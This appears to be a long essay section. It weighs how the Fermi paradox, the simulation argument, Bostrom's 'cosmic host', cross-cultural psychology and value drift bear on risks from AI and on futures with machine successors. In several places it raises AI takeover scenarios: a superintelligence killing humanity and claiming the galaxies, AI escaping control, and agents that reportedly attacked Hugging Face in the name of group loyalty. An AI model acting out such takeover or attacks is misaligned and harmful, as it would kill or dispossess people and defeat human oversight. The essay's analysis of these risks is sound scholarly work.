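The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible civilisation. We may have been lucky enough to pass the filter already, but if it is still ahead of us, we will probably die out or never leave the Solar System. Bostrom has argued that finding even extinct life on Mars would be bad news if it had begun independently of life on Earth, since it would suggest that life starts easily and that the filter comes later.

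Sandberg and colleagues find that we can learn very little about our own prospects from our failure to detect alien civilisations. Accounting for this failure changes their most uncertain estimates the most. Their median estimate for how often life begins falls by a factor of up to 10^37, while their median estimate for how long civilisations last falls by at most about half. The improbable step is therefore more likely to be in our past than in our future. This conclusion would change if biologists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

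There may also be no single filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that advanced life is rare because the universe is dangerous and life has to survive for a very long time to become advanced. In that case, our future would probably hold the same kinds of danger as our past.

### What being alone would do to the stakes

If nobody else will ever reach the 20 billion galaxies, human extinction could leave them all without any civilisation. If others would settle them instead, the loss would be only the difference between what we would have done with them and what the others would do.

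Suppose that humanity would have settled *G* galaxies, that others will settle a fraction *s* of these if we die out, and that each galaxy they settle is worth *q* times as much as one of ours. The loss from our extinction is then *G*(1 − *sq*). If others settle 90% of the galaxies and each is worth half as much as ours would have been, the loss is 55% of *G*. If their lives are as good as ours would have been, the loss is 10%. If they have no experiences, *q* may be zero, and the loss would be all of *G*. They might also fill their galaxies with suffering, in which case *q* is negative and the loss is greater than *G*.

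Nobody knows what *q* is, and any estimate of it is partly a judgement about how much the lives of radically different minds are worth. People who care mainly about those alive today can ignore this calculation, because aliens a billion light years away make no difference to how bad extinction would be for us.

### If others are already spreading

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from when humans appeared. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. Biologists use the same model for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation.

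Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that we appeared so early because civilisations face a deadline. If some expand quickly and take over everything they reach, new ones can arise only in the space that is still empty.

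Their model uses three numbers. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, which suggests between 3 and 12. They estimate how often expanding civilisations arise by assuming that our own date is typical of when they begin. They infer that these civilisations expand very fast, since slow ones would appear as large patches in the sky, and we see none. When a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, its first settlers arrive soon after the light that would reveal it, so few observers see one coming.

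Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's share would be roughly 700 to 200,000 times smaller than the 20 billion galaxies Ord thinks we could reach in an empty universe.

The main objection is that we may not be early. If planets of small stars are uninhabitable, for instance because flares strip away their atmospheres, most of the civilisations expected in the far future would never appear. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, which avoid many of these problems. Their estimate of how often civilisations arise also relies on a single date, that of our own civilisation's appearance.

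Their picture is hard to reconcile with an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues reason from our ignorance about how life begins, while Hanson and colleagues reason from when we appeared, and neither kind of evidence settles whether we are alone. If astronomers ever saw an expanding civilisation, they would have a much better answer. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that almost any plausible sighting would mean our expansion will eventually run into that civilisation's, even if it is extremely far away.

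Delay would lose us more of the universe if we had competitors. Suppose neighbours on every side are approaching as fast as we could travel, and we would meet them in 200 million years if we left now. If we left a million years later, we would meet them about 0.25% closer to home and lose about 0.75% of the volume we could have reached. This is nearly 40 times the loss in an empty universe, but a delay of a thousand years would still lose us less than 0.001%.

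If there are other civilisations near us, some kinds of human extinction would also be worse than others. If an asteroid killed us, those civilisations could eventually settle the galaxies we would have taken. But a superintelligence that killed us and then spread through space would reach those galaxies first, and if it built nothing of value, they would be lost to everyone.

### Whether AI explains the silence

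In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI may end other civilisations. He assumes that they invent AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical development. If they then die out, each one sends detectable signals for only a short time. If a new civilisation appeared in our galaxy every thousand years and lasted 200 years, an average of only 0.2 civilisations would exist at any moment, so we should not be surprised to hear nothing.

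An AI able to destroy its makers might also be able to build spacecraft, and it would have the same reasons to gather resources as any other ambitious system. AI could explain the silence only if it destroyed nearly every civilisation and then almost never spread into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that if civilisations able to expand are common and old, it is hard to explain why their expansion would stay local.

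*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes instead that machines do spread, but too quietly for us to notice, and recommends looking for alien probes as well as visibly re-engineered galaxies. Ord describes how even a very large civilisation could stay hidden by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer travel beyond the region the civilisation would eventually settle. The delay would waste starlight, but stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a patient civilisation might accept the loss.

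Our failure to find alien civilisations is poor evidence that AI kills its makers. A civilisation that kept control of its AI could have filled the galaxy, and so could an AI that escaped control. We see no sign of either, so we can't tell from their absence which outcome is more likely.

### Whether we live in a simulation

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. He concluded that at least one of these claims must be true:

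1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations choose to run many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity and only one in a thousand of those runs simulations, but each of these runs a billion simulated histories. For every real history like ours, there would be 1,000 simulated ones. People in both would have the same sort of evidence about where they are, so we should think the chance that we are simulated is about 99.9%. To avoid this conclusion, we have to suppose that there are very few simulations, either because almost no civilisations reach maturity or because almost no mature civilisations run them.

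The most important objection to Bostrom's simulation argument is that simulated people may not be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program would have experiences, but Seth thinks this is probably false. If Seth is right, we can tell from our own experiences that we are not computer simulations. Another objection is that everything we know about how powerful computers could become comes from studying this world. If this world is a simulation, the real one might have quite different physics.

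If the first claim is true, we are probably heading for extinction. If the third is true, distant galaxies may be simulated only in enough detail to look real, and whoever runs the simulation could stop it at any time, so the long-term future may be far smaller than it seems. If our descendants survive and run billions of simulated histories, the first two claims will look much less likely, and our descendants will have strong evidence that they are in a simulation too.

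### Whether other minds have already set the rules

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers whether we should take account of powerful minds elsewhere when we build our own. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over existence as a whole. Its members might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the people running our simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways it could. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

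Bostrom suggests that civilisations too far apart ever to meet might still follow common rules, because they could predict one another's choices and take these predictions into account. One civilisation might look after something we care about in its own region only if it expects minds like ours to do the same for it. Civilisations might also come to want similar things as they advance. He compares us to a guest in someone's house, who has reason to follow the house rules even if they seem odd.

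Bostrom thinks that if there are such rules, we should build a superintelligence that respects them, and that one devoted only to human interests might be objectionable. The host may want us to build one, since a superintelligence could work out the rules and follow them better than we can. For the same reason, the host may dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one, though it might accept a pause to make the system safer. Bostrom presents this as a draft and hedges nearly every step.

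*What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the main objection, which is that these ideas rest on poorly supported assumptions about how aliens and superintelligences think and what they want, and may be mostly impossible to test. We also have no idea what the host's rules are. It might want new superintelligences as trading partners, or it might prefer young civilisations not to create rivals. Bostrom admits he can't tell whether the host would prefer an AI aligned with humans to one that isn't. If the universe is infinite, nearly all its civilisations are too far away to ever affect us, so their existence alone gives us little reason to obey them.

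### Which conclusions survive

These unknowns make any estimate of the number of future lives unreliable. But for people who accept the expected-value argument, even pessimistic assumptions leave a great deal at stake. Suppose we can travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, with a 39% chance that we are alone and a one in three chance that we are in a simulation. Suppose also that we count the future in space as worthless if we have neighbours or are simulated. The expected number of galaxies is still 20 million × 0.39 × 2/3, or about five million.

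These galaxies only matter if humanity lasts long enough to reach them. If Thorstad's 20% risk in every century is right, we can expect to survive about four more centuries, which is too short to reach another galaxy. It would then make almost no difference whether there are five million galaxies or 20 billion. How long the danger lasts therefore matters more than the size of the universe.

Uncertainty about the universe does less to weaken the case for putting safety before speed. A delay of a few decades makes almost no difference on a cosmic scale, whether or not aliens exist, although it does matter to people who would die in the meantime. A catastrophe would also be just as bad for people alive today whether or not there are aliens. The same is true even if we are in a simulation, since the people around us are presumably as conscious as we are.

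There is also a good case for building AI systems with modest goals. Bostrom observes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with the same preference would have less reason to fight humans or another civilisation for more. If we turn out to be alone, we would lose little by building it, because it could leave almost all of the 20 billion galaxies to us.

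## How uncertainty about human nature changes the comparison

Calling a mind radically different assumes we know roughly what human minds have in common, and judging that it would create a bad future assumes we know what people value. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have given reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Whether humans have a nature

In 1986 the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that no set of traits makes someone human. Biologists treat a species as a branch of the tree of life, so an animal is a dog because of its ancestry, whatever its traits. Hull added that few traits are found in every member of a species and in no other species, and those that are may not last. For example, Descartes thought that language set humans apart, but some people never learn to speak. Hull also rejected the looser definition of a human as anything with enough traits from a list,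 because biologists who sort organisms by shared traits can divide them in indefinitely many ways.

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts all this but thinks we can still talk about human nature if we mean something more modest: the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs, being startled by sudden noises and being able to speak. A few people may lack any given trait, other animals may share it, and it may change over time. Machery compares a description of human nature to the entry for a bird in a field guide. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature in this sense, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience.

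Critics could object that this notion is too weak to be what people meant by human nature, since we can't use it to decide who counts as human or what a normal human should be like. Machery agrees that we can't. But calling a trait part of human nature in this sense still means that the trait is common and that upbringing alone can't explain it.

We can call a mind radically different from ours without knowing exactly where the range of human minds ends. But we do need to know roughly how wide that range is, and psychologists may have studied only a small part of it.

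### How much human minds vary

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reported that 96% of the people in studies from leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Many were American students. Henrich and colleagues call such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argue that they are often unusual compared with humanity as a whole.

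One of their examples is the ultimatum game. A player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40% to 50%, and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the 1990s some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved, universal sense of fairness.

Researchers then tried the game in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In almost half the societies, people also refused more often as offers grew too generous. In a version where the stranger can't refuse, Americans gave nearly twice as much on average as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. People gave more in societies that traded more in markets or belonged to a world religion.

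Suppose an AI system offered strangers very little and accepted whatever they offered. It would seem to lack any sense of fairness compared with American students, but it would play much like the people in some of these villages. Researchers who compare AI systems only with students could easily exaggerate how strange they are.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that the game may measure local rules for dealing with money and strangers, so people who make low offers might still be very fair to their neighbours. They also expect that a full survey would find many similarities between all peoples.

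Another of their examples has not held up so well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. In tests from the 1960s, American students thought the lines matched only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable effect. A popular explanation is that people learn the illusion by growing up among square corners. Amir and Firestone consider this almost certainly false in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025), because the illusion also affects other animals and people who were born blind and later gained their sight. They add that in tests from 1905, two forest peoples in India experienced it more strongly than the English did. But more recent tests with a wider range of illusions found large differences between city-dwellers in Britain and America and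 villagers in Namibia, so culture may still affect how people see.

The largest tests of whether psychological findings hold across countries have found little variation. *Kinds of Replication* describes Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Only 15 of the findings held up, and where the participants lived mostly made little difference. However, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* found that the project's samples varied little in culture and that the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues also concede that low variation in studies of this kind may not hold outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

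### Values that most societies share

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from every part of the world for moral agreement about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 cases where an account showed whether people thought such behaviour good or bad, they thought it good. In the other case, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated, though seven other passages about the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

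The agreement is impressive, but the evidence is stronger for some values than for others. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the societies, and dividing disputed goods in only nine. If a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed goods, there would still be about a 7.5% chance that nine societies chosen at random all approved of it. The researchers also counted a mere mention of "property rights" as a sign that people valued them, which made approval easy to find.

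The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, points out that people also make moral judgements about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that these judgements are hard to explain as forms of cooperation. The seven values may therefore be universal but not cover all of morality. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, later used a program to search accounts of 256 societies for words connected with the seven values, and again found most of the values in most societies, though counting words is a crude way to find out what people approve of.

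People who share these values may still want opposite things. Two peoples who admire bravery and loyalty can fight over the same valley, each thinking its own soldiers are the good ones. The same applies to machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face talked of sacrifice for the collective, which sounds like group loyalty, but such talk did not protect anyone outside the group.

Societies also seem to rank the values differently. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure this, but they had the impression that some societies put family above the group while others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. A superintelligence that tried to follow human values would have to decide whose ranking to use.

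### What people would want if they knew more

Some of these disagreements might disappear if people were better informed and had longer to think. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky begins with someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She reaches for box A because she thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and a helper who knew this would give it to her. The superintelligence would try to do the same for everyone on much harder questions. It would predict what each person would want after learning the facts, hearing the best arguments and resolving contradictions in their own wishes. It would act where people's informed wishes largely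 agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them. Yudkowsky also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. He has since said that the scheme is too complicated for anyone to try with the first superintelligence they build.

The proposal is attractive partly because it would not preserve today's mistakes. A superintelligence that had followed majority opinion in 1700 might have kept slavery going forever.

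The main objection is that different people might reach different conclusions. Two people who disagree about boiling lobsters may agree once they find out whether lobsters feel pain. But if one person puts family first and another puts the group first, it isn't clear what either could learn that would change their mind. The result may also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay, *On the limits of idealized values*, that we could imagine improving a person in many ways, and that nothing about the person determines which version's judgment should be final. If there are moral truths, as moral realists believe, people who thought for long enough might all find them, though they might also all make the same mistake.

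People may also fail to agree as a group even if each of them is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered this problem in voting. Suppose that humanity, after long reflection, consists of three equal groups who rank three of the futures described earlier:

| What the group cares about most | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing ourselves | Gradual change | Machine successors | Benevolent AI dictator |
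| People alive today | Benevolent AI dictator | Gradual change | Machine successors |
| The number of good lives | Machine successors | Benevolent AI dictator | Gradual change |

Two-thirds of people prefer the dictator to gradual change, two-thirds prefer gradual change to the successors, and two-thirds prefer the successors to the dictator. So whichever future the superintelligence chose, most people would have preferred one of the others.

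Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it should then leave the choice open. But all three groups could agree that the worst future is one in which everyone dies and machines that feel nothing take over. So people could rule out some of the worst futures even if they never agree on the best one.

Uncertainty about our own values also counts against the benevolent dictator, because nobody could correct the dictator's mistakes. A world under such a dictator would rank lower than a poorer, more disorderly one in which people could still change their minds.

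### Whether our descendants will share our values anyway

Human values have changed enormously over the past few centuries, and many of ours would have shocked our ancestors. Robin Hanson expects this "value drift" to continue, so that our distant descendants will seem alien to us whether they are biological or artificial. He therefore thinks that people who fear AI are often wrong to compare a future with powerful AI to one run by people like us. Preventing value drift might take a world government strong enough to control what everyone believes, which he considers a greater danger. He also regards AI systems as a kind of descendant, since they inherit so much from human culture.

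Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values and replaces the rest at random. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, only 13% of the original values would remain. If we scored that future at 13 out of 100, and a peaceful handover to machines at 10, the handover would score only three points lower, rather than the 90 points lower it would score if human values never changed. Machine successors would therefore rank much closer to a purely human future than most people think, because the human future would be worse by our standards than we had assumed.

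This argument is a much weaker excuse for extinction. If an AI system killed everyone next year, we would lose our lives as well as whatever our descendants might have valued. However far their values might have drifted from ours, that drift would not make up for these losses.

It also isn't clear that values drift without limit. Many of the societies that Curry and colleagues studied had lived apart for thousands of years, yet they all approved of helping relatives and returning favours, probably because they had inherited similar brains and faced similar problems, such as raising children and living with neighbours. An AI system need not have either, so its values could drift further than any human society's have. Hanson has also recently become more worried about drift among humans, because he thinks modern cultures are acquiring habits, such as having very few children, that will eventually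 make them shrink.

### Whether difference is bad in itself

Hanson has also accused people who fear AI of prejudice against minds unlike their own. Carlsmith considers this charge in a 2024 series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He has some sympathy with it, and wants people to meet new kinds of mind with curiosity and gentleness. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, and whose love and respect for them did not stop one from killing and eating him.

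Carlsmith replies to Hanson that the usual worry is about what AI systems might do, not what they are made of or how oddly they think. A system that killed people and took everything they had would be doing wrong, just as humans would be if they did the same. Machines that lived peacefully beside us would not raise the same worry, even if they cared about things we found baffling.

Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful enough system with values only slightly different from ours could lead to a future with almost nothing in it that we care about. Carlsmith points out that people's values may also differ slightly from one another's, especially after long reflection. If a small difference is enough for disaster, people who share Yudkowsky's fears should also be afraid of giving unlimited power to their neighbours. Humans do seem likely to be much more like each other than like machines, but nobody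 knows how far apart humans would end up if they could think for a thousand years.

If Carlsmith is right, unlimited power is dangerous whoever holds it, and dividing power among many people and systems looks better than depending on a single system having exactly the right goals. He is encouraged by liberal societies, where people with incompatible religions live side by side because they respect one another's bodies, property and agreements. He would like to extend some of this respect to AI systems, partly because they may have interests that we could violate.

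But people have found such arrangements easiest to keep when each side could hurt the other. Europeans signed many treaties with weaker peoples and broke them when convenient. A superintelligence would have little to fear from us, so it would have to value keeping its word as an end in itself, and getting it to do so is part of the alignment problem.

On this view, how a future comes about matters as well as what it contains. Moravec's robots could be acceptable heirs if people freely chose to make way for them, but not if the robots reached the same future by killing everyone. Tegmark's "enslaved god" would also rank lower than it does for someone who counts only human welfare, because if the system has experiences, the abundance it produces depends on slavery.

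### When humans are the different minds

People might also become radically different minds themselves. As Machery says, human nature can change, and drugs, gene editing or brain implants could change it much faster than evolution does. Suppose a woman alters her brain to need less sleep, then to worry less, and then to grieve only briefly when a friend dies. She approves each change before she makes it. After a hundred such changes, she might have goals and feelings that would have horrified her at the start, even though no one forced or deceived her.

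Copying a brain into software would be a larger step. Engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, work out how each neuron behaves, and simulate them all together. This is far beyond present technology. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of its connections would not be enough to show how each neuron behaves.

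In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a world full of such copies, which he calls "ems". He expects most of them to descend from fewer than a thousand people, whom employers choose because they work well. A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as we do, and the economy doubles every month or so. Because anyone can make another copy cheaply, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the computer an em runs on.

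The ems would start with human memories, goals and concepts, so they would be much less alien than any AI system built from scratch. But they would go through a thousand years of experience in one year, so the drift that Hanson expects over many centuries might take them little more than a year. Competition could also change the em population without changing any individual em's mind. If half the ems never wanted time off, and their number doubled every month while the number of others stayed the same, they would outnumber the others by about 1,000 to 1 after ten months.

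Whether this would be a disaster depends on who counts as humanity. A world with no living human bodies might be a success to someone who thinks copies can carry on humanity's potential, but it would be extinction to someone who thinks a person has to be a living animal. It also depends on how good the ems' lives are. Hanson thinks most of them would find life worth living despite the low wages, but a world where enormous numbers of people do little except work is far from what most of us would call paradise.

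If Seth is right that digital computers can't be conscious, the ems would experience nothing. An accurate copy of a person would still say that she felt well and was glad she had been copied, because it would reproduce whatever in her brain made her talk that way. Reassured by copies of their friends, people could copy themselves and give up their bodies one by one. The result would be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society with no one conscious to enjoy it.
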